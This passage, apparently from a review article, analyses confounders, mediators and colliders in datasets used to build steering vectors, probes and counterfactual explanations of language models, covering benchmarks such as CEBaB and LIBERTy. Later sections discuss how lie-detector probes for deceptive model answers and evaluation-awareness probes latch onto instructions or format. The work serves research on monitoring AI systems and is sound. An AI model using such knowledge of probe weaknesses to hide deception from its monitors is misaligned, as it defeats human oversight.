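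The rule also applies to the restaurant reviews in CEBaB. Food and service both influence the star rating, so it is a collider, and a researcher comparing reviews of good and bad service shouldn't match them on stars. For example, a four-star review that complains about the waiter probably describes excellent food. In Gat and colleagues' graph, length is part of an unobserved background variable that none of the four aspects influences. Under that assumption, matching on length would leave the average effect unbiased and make the estimate more precise. In the politeness graph, the concept does influence length, so matching on length would be overcontrol.

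### Ranking effects in the right order

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations called order-faithfulness. A method meets it if, on average over datasets, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect, even if its estimates of the effect sizes are wrong. This can be enough for someone auditing a hiring model, who may mainly want to know whether gender matters more than experience.

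They prove a two-part theorem. Under one part, comparing a model's outputs on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful if the approximation errors average to zero. This follows almost immediately, because the errors cancel and leave the causal concept effect.

The other part concerns methods that use only the observed texts, the model's outputs and the labels for the concept. One such method takes the difference in the model's average output between polite and curt replies. Gat and colleagues argue that a hidden confounder can reverse the true order of two effects without changing any of the data these methods use.

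Suppose making a reply polite raises a model's score by 0.5, making it technical raises the score by 0.3, and a method ranks the two effects correctly. A hidden variable, the reply's source, completely determines whether the reply is polite. A second model scores replies the same way, but also adds 0.4 to every curt reply and subtracts 0.4 from every reply that comes from the curt source. These adjustments always cancel in the collected data, so both models give the same scores and the method returns the same ranking. But when an editor makes a curt reply polite, the reply loses the bonus and keeps the penalty. Politeness raises the second model's score by only 0.1, less than the 0.3 from making the reply technical, so the ranking is wrong for that model.

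(The published proof has these two signs the other way round, which would increase the effect of politeness instead of shrinking it. Swapping them repairs the argument. The source would also have to leave some trace in the text, such as its formatting, for a real model to react to it.)

The theorem's guarantee for counterfactuals depends heavily on the errors averaging to zero. If the target is the total effect, an editor who always keeps length fixed makes the same error every time, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to matching when a hidden source separates the polite texts from the curt ones, because every match then comes from the wrong source.

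### Rewriting beats matching on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues tested rewriting and matching on CEBaB's human-edited reviews. They calculated error by averaging three distances between the estimated and measured effects, over 24 types of change and five models that predict star ratings. They also tried averaging ten rewrites or matches for each review.

| Method | Error, one rewrite or match | Error, ten |
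|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the labels of the other aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

For learned matching, they trained an encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. Training moved a review's vector towards those of ChatGPT's rewrites and of other reviews with the same labels for the remaining aspects, and away from those of reviews in which some other aspect had changed. Adding the human-written counterfactuals to the pool of candidates cut the error from 0.52 to 0.09, because the encoder could pick out a good match but the ordinary pool seldom contained one.

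Averaging ten rewrites or matches lowered the error for every method. But none of these results can show whether to hold mediators fixed, because CEBaB's graph has no arrows between aspects.

### Texts generated from a written-out graph

Toker and colleagues generated three datasets for LIBERTy: personal statements from job applicants, forum posts about symptoms, and interviews with nurses who may face violence at work. For each dataset, they wrote a structural causal model with an equation for every concept, and all three causal graphs have arrows between concepts. GPT-4o then turned the concept values into texts averaging 300 to 350 words, using a persona and a narrative template for variety.

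To make a counterfactual, they set one concept to a new value and recompute everything downstream of it, keeping the random noise in the equations unchanged. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same persona and template. It always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling adds no differences.

One published pair of interviews begins with James, a male nurse in psychiatry. The equation for department adds 0.5 for men. When Toker and colleagues change the nurse's gender, the department score falls and the nurse moves to intensive care. The new interview therefore differs in gender and department, but not in age, race or years of nursing. An editor told to change only the gender would have left the nurse in psychiatry.

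The job applications show how much this can matter. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and the two main equations are

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + work experience) + noise,

with each result rounded to a whole number and kept within its scale. Gender appears in no other equation for a concept. Toker and colleagues took general tendencies from US labour statistics, but they don't claim that the equations describe real hiring.

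A woman whose race and age codes are both 1 and whose education noise is 0.35 has an education score of 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.15, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. As a man she would score 1.55, which rounds to a master's. If her work-experience code is 1, she has no certificates or volunteering, and the noise in her quality score is −0.2, her quality score with a bachelor's degree is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4, which rounds to "not recommended". With a master's degree it would be 0.7, which rounds to "potential hire". An editor who changes her gender but keeps her bachelor's degree would therefore conclude that gender makes no difference to her rating.

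Multiplying the coefficients along each path, and ignoring the rounding, gives the average effect of raising a concept's code by one.

| Concept | Total effect on quality score | Effect with all other concepts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.22 | 0 |
| Age group | 0.41 | 0 |
| Education | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Work experience | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Certificates | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These are effects on the quality label. A classifier that reads the statement could also react to words that reveal gender, so gender can still directly affect its output when education is fixed. Someone checking a classifier for discrimination might want to measure that direct effect. LIBERTy's reference values are total effects, so they combine the classifier's reaction to gender with its reaction to the resulting change in education.

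The texts don't always express the concepts. Human annotators could find or infer 84.7% of the concept values in the job applications, compared with 97.9% in the nurse interviews and 100% in the medical posts. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's filters suppress socially sensitive details.

### Four prompts for the same edit

Toker and colleagues used the job applications to compare four rewriting prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the edits, and three fine-tuned classifiers supplied the outputs. Order-faithfulness here is the share of output classes for which the method correctly ranks two possible changes to a text by the size of their effect.

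| Prompt | What the printed version asks for | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Change the concept and keep all other aspects unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | Change the concept; causally linked concepts may need adjusting | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Change the concept and keep the listed confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | As above; the listed mediators may need adjusting | 0.57 | 0.54 |

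The paper says that the Mediators and Confounders prompt performed best, as the causal rule predicts, and uses it in the other experiments. But in the paper's own figures, that prompt ranks third of four on both measures. Fix All had the best results, though it is unclear what that prompt was. The paper describes it as fixing the values of all other concepts, but the printed prompt lets linked concepts change and is subtitled "Flexible Change".

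If the experiment used the prompts as printed, its results give the rule some support. The prompt that forbade other changes did worst, and the three that allowed them did better. But spelling out which concepts were confounders and which were mediators didn't help. If the description of Fix All is accurate instead, holding every other concept fixed worked best, which counts against the rule. The subtitle makes the first reading more likely. Either way, the differences are small, and for one of the classifiers the error ranged only from 0.71 to 0.73.

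The most detailed prompt may also leave race and age unprotected. It tells Gemini to preserve the concept's parents in the graph, but gender has none. Race and age aren't downstream of gender either, so the prompt doesn't list them, and Gemini is free to alter them. For matching, this omission would be harmless on average, because race and age are unrelated to gender in this dataset. But a rewriter can create a relation that wasn't there, for example by making every male applicant older. Rewriting instructions should therefore protect everything that isn't downstream of the concept, including covariates that aren't confounders.

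### Rewriting loses to matching on LIBERTy

Across all three datasets and five models, rewriting did worse than every form of matching, the reverse of the result on CEBaB.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
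| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark's counterfactuals were made. People wrote CEBaB's by making small edits, and language models edit in much the same way, so CEBaB partly rewards imitating human editors. LIBERTy's counterfactuals follow from its equations, which Gemini never saw. Matched texts come from the same equations as the reference texts, so they reflect the right relations between concepts. Gat and colleagues' second benchmark fits this account. GPT-4 wrote its counterfactual tweets, and ChatGPT's rewrites again beat learned matching, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59.

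This can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting did worst on the medical posts, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. In the causal graph for those posts, five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom. To remove dizziness correctly, for example, an editor only has to delete it and leave the rest of the post unchanged.

Part of the trouble may be that GPT-4o rewrites the whole post for the reference, while Gemini edits a few phrases. In the published example, the only intended change is to remove a slight weakness, but the new version also gains a sentence about how fulfilling the patient's job is. If that sentence changes a model's output, the change counts towards the measured effect. For Llama-3.1, the measured effects of all seven concepts in the nurse interviews lie between 0.208 and 0.227, so they seem to reflect rewriting in general more than the individual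 concepts. Such incidental changes would mostly cancel in an averaged direction, unless the writing model makes the same ones every time.

The success of label matching also fits poorly with the causal rule. Label matching looks for a text that agrees on all the other concepts, including mediators, and accepts one mismatch only if no perfect match exists, so it should estimate something close to the direct effect. Yet on the job applications, label matching came closer to the total effects than rewriting did, with an error of 0.46 against 0.52, even though the rewriting prompt allowed mediators to change. None of the methods matched on confounders alone. Comparing such a method with matching on every concept would test the rule much more directly than comparing matching with rewriting.

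The best method is even harder to reconcile with the rule. An encoder trained to predict the label tends to place texts with similar predicted labels close together, so matching on its vectors nearly holds the outcome fixed. We would expect that to shrink the estimated effect, and on CEBaB a similar method using one match did no better than a random match. Toker and colleagues think the method works on LIBERTy because the encoder has learned what matters for the task. It probably also helps when the encoder is similar to the model under study. The encoder is a DeBERTa model, and the error was 0.16 when the model under study was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o.

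LEACE is the only method in the table that edits activations. Toker and colleagues used it to erase a symptom from a model's activations and took the resulting change in the model's output as the symptom's effect. They did this only for the medical posts, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning. On those posts and the same three models, the average error was 0.65 for LEACE, 0.59 for rewriting and 0.29 for the best matching method.

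We would expect confounding to produce a poor result here, because migraine causes both dizziness and light sensitivity, so erasing one also removes some of the other. But the implementation notes suggest a simpler cause, which is that Toker and colleagues computed the erasure from the last layer's activations and applied it at the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors. The same direction may not represent the same symptom in both layers, so the experiment is weak evidence about erasure computed and applied at the same layer.

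### Language models also edit what isn't downstream

Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro might follow a causal graph better. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,377 very short stories, each with a request to rewrite it as if one event had been different. A rewrite passes only if everything downstream of the event changes appropriately and everything else stays the same. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, and the much smaller Gemma 27B 48.5%.

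The models generally changed things that should have stayed fixed more often than they failed to change things downstream of the change. In one story, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude removed the fracture from the story. The correct rewrite keeps the fracture and has the medical staff question the decision.

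Claude's version describes the sort of patient who usually gets physiotherapy, so it changes the cause of the treatment along with the treatment. A model that rewrites insults from a football thread as polite replies could make the same mistake by turning the argument into a friendly chat. The pairs would then contain the confounding that the team wrote them to avoid. Raghavan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge the rewrites, and its verdicts largely agreed with those of three human experts. The study's stories average 38 words and were designed to test causal reasoning, so the failure rate for ordinary edits to customer-service replies could be quite different.

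### What to ask for when writing pairs

A team that wants to measure the direct effect of politeness should name the mediators to hold fixed in its contrastive pairs. The natural instruction for this, "Change only the politeness and keep everything else the same", is vague because a polite reply has to contain different words, and the editor must guess which differences count as "everything else".

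To capture the total effect, the team could ask for the reply the same writer would have sent if they had been polite. The instruction should keep the customer's message, the topic and the facts of the case the same, and say that length and phrasing may change. Or the team could follow LIBERTy and generate both replies from the same message and persona, changing only the instruction about politeness. Raghavan and colleagues' results suggest checking both kinds of pair for changes in topic and facts.

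With both methods, the language model determines how much longer a polite reply becomes. Toker and colleagues can check an effect like this against their equations, but nobody has equations for real replies. The team could instead compare the length gap in its pairs with the gap from the coin-toss experiment described earlier.

Newer work tries to learn the graph from data. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a language model identify concepts in a set of texts, generates chains of counterfactuals from those texts, and infers a causal graph from the originals and counterfactuals together. This could help when nobody knows how the concepts relate. But if the model that writes the counterfactuals tends to change two concepts together, the graph may show a causal link that only reflects this tendency.

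These benchmarks score only a model's outputs, so they don't show how far a direction moves when mediators stay fixed. A fairly simple test with LIBERTy's data would be to average the activation differences over the gender pairs in the job applications, then do the same for edits that change gender but keep education fixed. If the derivations for activations are right, the first vector should contain an education component that the second lacks, and the pairs that change education would show that component's direction.

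## Experiments that skew or balance activation datasets

A few experiments do study directions, either by changing which texts go into a contrastive dataset and measuring the resulting direction, or by testing an existing direction on texts where a covariate no longer correlates with the concept.

### A planted topic skew

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), reports the most direct test. It uses ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include dog training, fishing and islands. The experimenters clustered the instructions' activations into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The other, which they call balanced, kept the natural mix of topics, so it could still contain any link between topic and concept in AxBench.

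Topic is a confounder here because the experimenters' sampling rule gave the target concept its unusual mix of topics. The graph therefore contains the path concept ← sampling → topic → activation, as with the hotel help desk and the gaming forum. Some AxBench concepts are close to being topics themselves, which makes the natural part of the link between concept and topic harder to classify, but the part that the sampling added is not an effect of the concept.

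They computed a direction by subtracting the grand mean (the average of all the concepts' means) from the target concept's mean activation, then steered a model with it. A second language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

| Direction | Data | Score | Cosine with topic direction |
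|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean difference | Natural mix | 0.565 | – |
| Grand-mean difference | Skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Same, with the known topic direction removed | Skewed | 0.583 | 0 |
| CCS | Skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew lowered the plain direction's score by 46%. A cosine of 0.849 means that the topic component was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. Deleting that component raised the score to slightly above its level on the natural mix, so the component seems to account for the whole loss. Deleting it required topic labels, but CCS recovered most of the loss without them.

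CCS works as follows:

1. Subtract the grand mean from every activation.
2. For each concept, compute the scatter along every direction, meaning the average squared distance of its texts from the grand mean.
3. Take the target's scatter and subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts.
4. Find the k directions in which the result is largest.
5. Keep only the part of the target's grand-mean difference that lies in those directions.

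CCS doesn't need topic labels because texts about the other concepts also vary in topic, so they scatter widely along the topic direction. How much of the topic it removes depends on r. Suppose 90% of the target's texts and 20% of all the others are about one topic, and the topic moves activations enough that the plain direction has a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. If CCS keeps one direction, that direction's cosine with the topic direction is 0.82 at r = 1, 0.23 at r = 10 and 0.07 at r = 30. A small r barely helps because the skew has moved the target's own texts away from the grand mean, so they scatter more along the topic direction than the other texts do.

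This fits the tuning results in the main experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing r separately for each concept instead of fixing it at 1 raised the AxBench score from 0.61 to 0.75. Choosing k as well raised it only to 0.78.

The same arithmetic applies if the covariate is length and the concept makes texts longer. CCS would remove the length component too, which is overcontrol if the team wants the total effect. The experimenters list differences in length and style among the confounds that CCS should remove, but they don't separate length caused by the concept from length caused by how the texts were collected.

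Their score could reveal some overcontrol, because the concept rating would fall if the projection removed something that readers recognise as part of the concept. But none of the three ratings depends on length, so a vector that had lost its length component could score as well as before. Another of their tests may show the projection removing too much. The score rose as they added concepts to the comparison, peaked at 20 and declined at 50, and they mention correlated concepts as a possible reason. Penalising what the target shares with a correlated concept would remove part of the target.

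CCS also kept only 88% of its own score when the data were skewed, even though hardly any topic information remained in its direction. One possible reason is that concept and topic interact, so texts from a single topic show only how the concept appears in that topic.

### Shuffled answer letters

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that balancing a harmless covariate doesn't make steering reliable. They shuffled the answer letters A and B, as well as Yes and No in the datasets that used those answers. The letter is assigned at random, so the behaviour can't influence it. It therefore isn't a mediator, and balancing it carries no risk of overcontrol.

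They tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they added the vector at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour. They call the slope of this preference against the multiple "steerability". If a vector contained only the behaviour and the model responded to it evenly, the slope would be the same whichever letter labelled that answer.

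The steering vector worked better when the target answer was B on a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. Steering towards Yes was generally easier than steering towards No. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

Shuffling keeps the letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model equally responsive to the vector in both cases. Tan and colleagues point out that debiasing the dataset won't fix this, since they had already debiased theirs. They didn't compute unshuffled vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shuffling helped. Leaving such a covariate unbalanced can do serious harm. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a vector tied to one answer label cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on problems the model could already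 solve.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines the causes of this unreliability in 36 datasets of the same kind, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector. Checking these two properties can help identify unreliable vectors, but a good result is not evidence that a vector is free of confounding. If every polite reply were also ten words longer, the extra length would make the differences point in more similar directions.

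Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven ways and got vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports an even larger difference in direction between vectors from a standard recipe and vectors predicted by a network. The two kinds reached comparable accuracy at imitating an author's style, yet their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05 at every layer, about what we would expect from unrelated vectors.

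If two nearly unrelated vectors can get the same steering score, so can a vector that has lost its length component and one that has kept it. To detect overcontrol, a team therefore has to measure length in the outputs or compare the vectors themselves.

### Deleting features with sparse autoencoders

Some researchers try to remove confounders from the vector instead of balancing the dataset. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. People can often tell what these vectors, called features, represent. In principle, a team could find the topic feature in its politeness vector and remove it.

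Zhao and colleagues find the features that best distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, amplify them, and compute the direction from the edited activations. This improved steering success over the unedited baselines. The method should suppress properties unrelated to the label, such as mentions of pets in the earlier example, but it cannot suppress a confounder, because a confounder also distinguishes the two sets. In the refund data, the method could easily amplify a refund feature.

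*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses feature descriptions to subtract a weighted sum of features that look spurious and add features that fit the concept. This can remove a refund feature. But a feature described as "long, detailed text" also seems unrelated to politeness, so the method might remove it even if politeness causes the length. The team can learn from a description what a feature responds to, but they still have to work out why that property differs between the sets.

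In a third approach, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each activation from the positive texts with its nearest neighbour from the negative texts and trains an autoencoder on the differences. This matches on the whole activation, so the paired texts will tend to share a topic, which helps with confounding, but also any mediators the model represents.

Using an existing sparse autoencoder to interpret a finished steering vector can give misleading results. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested this with a vector for accepting correction, computed from 340 prompt pairs in Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature had a value of 95.04, but it still had a value of 89.06 when the input was a vector of zeros. Most of the value therefore came from a constant that the autoencoder adds to every input. This constant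 normally offsets part of the activation, but subtracting activations to compute the steering vector removes that part.

A second problem is that the autoencoder allows only positive weights. About 51% of the features active in Mayne and colleagues' prompts were stronger on the negative side, and so should have negative weights in the vector. The autoencoder can instead give weight to an unrelated feature that happens to point the opposite way, so a team looking for a length component could miss it or find something else in its place. They suggest decomposing the activations of both sets first and then subtracting, which avoids both problems but doubles the opportunities for error in the decomposition.

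### Style directions that carry content

People write about different things in different styles, so a direction for formality can easily contain a subject. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, call this content pollution. They avoid the need for paired texts by changing the model instead:

1. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on texts in one style, and another adapter on texts in the contrasting style. The training pulls the activations of same-style texts together and pushes those of different styles apart.
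2. Give the model the same input with and without an adapter, and subtract the average activations over the tokens it generates.
3. Keep the eight directions along which these differences vary most, and combine the differences with an average that resists outliers.

They compared this with averaged differences between texts, using Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4.1 rated the outputs from 1 to 10. Their method scored 8.61 for formality when steering towards formal writing, compared with 6.83 for averaged differences. When steering towards conceptually complex explanations, their method scored 8.42 for difficulty and averaged differences scored 8.00. Dropping the subtraction in step 2 lowered their method's difficulty rating to 7.90.

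Using the same input cancels the input's content, but not content that the adapter picked up in training. If the formal texts were mostly about law, an adapter could learn to separate the styles partly by legal vocabulary, and the vector would include that vocabulary. Wang and colleagues describe a similar fault in a rival fine-tuning method. Its outputs were about 100 tokens long, like its training data, while other methods produced about 500 tokens. Their ratings cover style, relevance, fluency and accuracy, so the ratings don't measure how much content remains in their own vectors.

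Content can also be downstream of style. In one of their examples, a question about electric fields and spacetime gets a more technical answer as they steer towards complexity, and the answer eventually cites the Einstein–Maxwell equations. A writer who decides to explain something at a specialist level chooses different facts, so the equations are part of the total effect. Steering towards complexity also made the writing more formal, which they regard as a natural association, but a team that wants complexity without formality would see it as contamination.

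They also scored the outputs with readability formulas such as the Flesch grade level, which could have detected overcontrol. The grade level rises with sentence and word length. Complex explanations tend to have longer sentences, so a vector from data balanced for sentence length should raise the grade level less. Their vector raised it to 22.78, compared with 19.98 for the averaged differences, but they had no length-balanced version to compare.

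For reasoning tasks, *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the content of the question by projection. The question comes before the reasoning, so its subject can be a confounder but not a mediator. The paper notes that the projection would weaken the vector if question content and behaviour overlapped. It tests whether the removed directions contain content by using probes trained to identify which of seven areas of mathematics a question came from. The probe was more accurate on the removed part than on the remainder, by 14 points with four directions and 48 points with sixteen. In practice, adding the projection to a method that already filtered its examples gained only 0.8 points.

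Many datasets leave such differences unbalanced. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) computes emotion vectors, without reweighting, from a collection with very unequal numbers of examples per emotion, and acknowledges that the vectors may partly reflect those frequencies.

### Lie detectors and the instructions that produce lies

Lie detection research has tested the effect of unbalanced data more thoroughly, using probes instead of steering. Researchers usually get a model to lie by instructing it to. The instruction affects both whether the model lies and its activations, so it is a confounder.

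von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, who would get the answer wrong. In the first test, each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. In the second, the researchers put both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt, which gives the prompt the same distribution in both sets.

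A third test separates truth from obedience. The user asks the model to compute a sum and put the answer in square brackets. One response gives the correct answer in round brackets and the other gives a wrong answer in square brackets, so a probe that has learned to detect obedience will score the wrong answer higher.

The table gives the probability that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B scores a random true answer above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false answer above every true one.

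| What the probe's training data contrast | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The same facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after such instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
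| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the instruction was the same for true and false answers, and their performance barely changed when the prompt stopped being informative. The next two, trained on data in which the instruction differed, fell below chance. The rule about confounders predicts this difference. However, the probes also differ in their topics and in which tokens they read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, and a probe trained on role-play scenarios fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

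The last probe is closer to an experiment. Von Klinski and colleagues took the first probe's recipe and added one more topic, along with questions for which the system prompt orders a wrong answer, so that the true answer is the disobedient one. The probe's score on the third test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. They had designed the data to raise that score, so the improvement on the persona tests is better evidence that the change helped.

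Using a probe instead of difference-in-means probably mattered too. A third of the new training data pairs truth with disobedience. If a false statement counts as disobeying a request for a fact, the other two thirds pair truth with obedience, so the gap in obedience between true and false statements is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A difference-in-means vector from the same data would still contain a third of the obedience vector. A probe can avoid this because the new examples penalise any reliance on obedience.

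Other work also suggests that probes respond to instructions. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes can still identify the preceding instruction when the inserted answers state nothing that could be true or false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of system prompt and 2.5% to the training data. It interprets this as a sign that probes detect an intention to deceive, but sensitivity to prompt wording could produce the same figures. *Position* (2026) found high false-alarm rates when a model was being sarcastic, playing a wrong-answers-only game or translating someone else's deceptive line.

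Von Klinski and colleagues also treat likelihood as a confounder, though it is arguably a mediator, because a model ordinarily assigns a statement a high probability partly because it is true. In their test, they set truth against likelihood by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation. Someone building a lie detector still has good reason to exclude likelihood, because a model that is lying will assign a high probability to its own lies. But a probe scores better on their tests if it ignores likelihood, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm from excluding it.

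The list of covariates is also incomplete. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests that separate truth from another property (obedience, likelihood and the persona's beliefs), but scored 0.171 with the persona prompts. Some other property of those prompts must have caused the low score.

### Format and length as possible mediators

None of these experiments balances a known mediator and then measures what the direction loses. Refusals would be an easy test case. *Genesis Steering* (2026) points out that refusals and compliant answers can differ in length, style and register. Refusing often makes an answer shorter, so length can be a mediator. Two tests, one on format and one on length, come close, but neither treats its covariate as a mediator.

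*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations of format and purpose: chat requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often each Llama-3.1-8B probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

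| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue benchmark | Chats | Chats in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats only | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone barely affected it, so tone doesn't explain the result. Length doesn't explain it either, at least in training, because Devbunova sampled the chats to match the length distribution of the benchmark questions. The median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for chats before this matching. The other two groups didn't have matched lengths.

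The second probe does much better, but it may have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark's typical lines, since its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. It also classified none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a safety benchmark, as evaluations, which would be surprising if it had learned to detect evaluations.

Whether format should count as a confounder depends on the research question. People who write tests choose multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark, so the purpose of a prompt causes its format, and format is a mediator. The total effect of being an evaluation includes the part that passes through format. Devbunova wanted to know whether a model recognises a test without the usual layout, which is a question about the direct effect, so balancing format makes sense. We can't tell from the results what was lost by balancing, because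 the probe's accuracy on real benchmark questions was already close to 100% and stayed there, and Devbunova didn't steer with either direction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) balances more covariates at once. It builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair share a task, style, length and topic, but differ in whether the wording suggests a test or a real request. The paper doesn't compare this direction with one built from unmatched prompts, so the effect of the matching is unknown.

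*Rift* (2026) controls for prompt length when measuring how widely a prompt's activations spread across different directions. For 20 geographical facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the spread was 1.489 times as large when the prompt told the model to lie as when it asked for an honest answer. The prompts for lies were also longer because they included role-play instructions. When neutral filler tokens made the honest prompts equally long, the ratio fell to 1.326.

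The extra length is a mediator if the concept is being told to lie, and about a third of the excess passed through it. If the concept is lying itself, length is a confounder, because the instruction causes both the lie and the length. In either case, the filler removes the length difference but leaves the difference in wording. *Rift* concludes that the gap is due to deception and not length, partly because the measure separated lying from honest prompts perfectly both before and after the padding. But the measure was already at its maximum before the padding, so it didn't register a change that the ratio shows clearly.

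## Datasets filtered by a model's answers or a judge's score

Researchers often build a contrastive dataset by instructing a model to show a trait in some responses and avoid it in others, then discarding responses that ignored the instruction. A team studying politeness could generate polite and curt replies, have a second model score their politeness, and drop replies meant to be polite that scored low and replies meant to be curt that scored high. Most of the discarded replies would be bad examples. But because several properties of a text can influence its score, the filter may select on a collider, as the earlier filter on quality ratings did.

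### What determines which texts survive

Suppose first that the chance of keeping a text depends only on the concept. For example, a team has twice as many polite replies as curt ones and deletes half of the polite ones at random. The remaining polite replies have about the same average length and mix of topics and wording as before, so the direction changes only by random error.

A filter that checks whether the trait appears in the text changes the concept. Before filtering, a reply is labelled polite because the model was instructed to be polite. The filter keeps only the replies in that set that are actually polite, so the concept becomes expressed politeness. Researchers running medical trials face a similar choice when some patients don't take their pills. Comparing all patients by the treatment they were assigned preserves the randomisation but understates the drug's effect. Comparing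 only the patients who followed instructions can introduce other differences, because those patients may be healthier or more careful.

In some datasets, the two examples in a pair differ only in the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses training pairs in which the same sentence, such as a fact about the blue whale, follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive. A probe trained on these pairs can only learn how the instruction changes the activations. That may be enough for some purposes, but a lie detector should respond to whether the model is lying.

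A filter does harm when it also responds to a property other than the one it is meant to select. If a judge gives longer replies higher politeness scores, the filter keeps long polite replies and short curt ones. The length gap between the two sets is then larger than the gap that politeness causes, so even a team that wants the total effect of politeness, including its effect on length, gets a vector that overweights length.

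### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, follow the same recipe for seven traits:

1. Write five system prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under these prompts.
3. Have GPT-4.1-mini score each response out of 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only responses that score at least 50 on both.
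4. Compute difference-in-means, using the average activation over each remaining response.

Both sides answer the same questions, so before step 3 the question is unrelated to the instruction. The causal graph has these paths to the trait score:

- instruction → trait in the response → score
- question → trait in the response → score
- length, fluency and other features of the response → score, to the extent that the judge favours them

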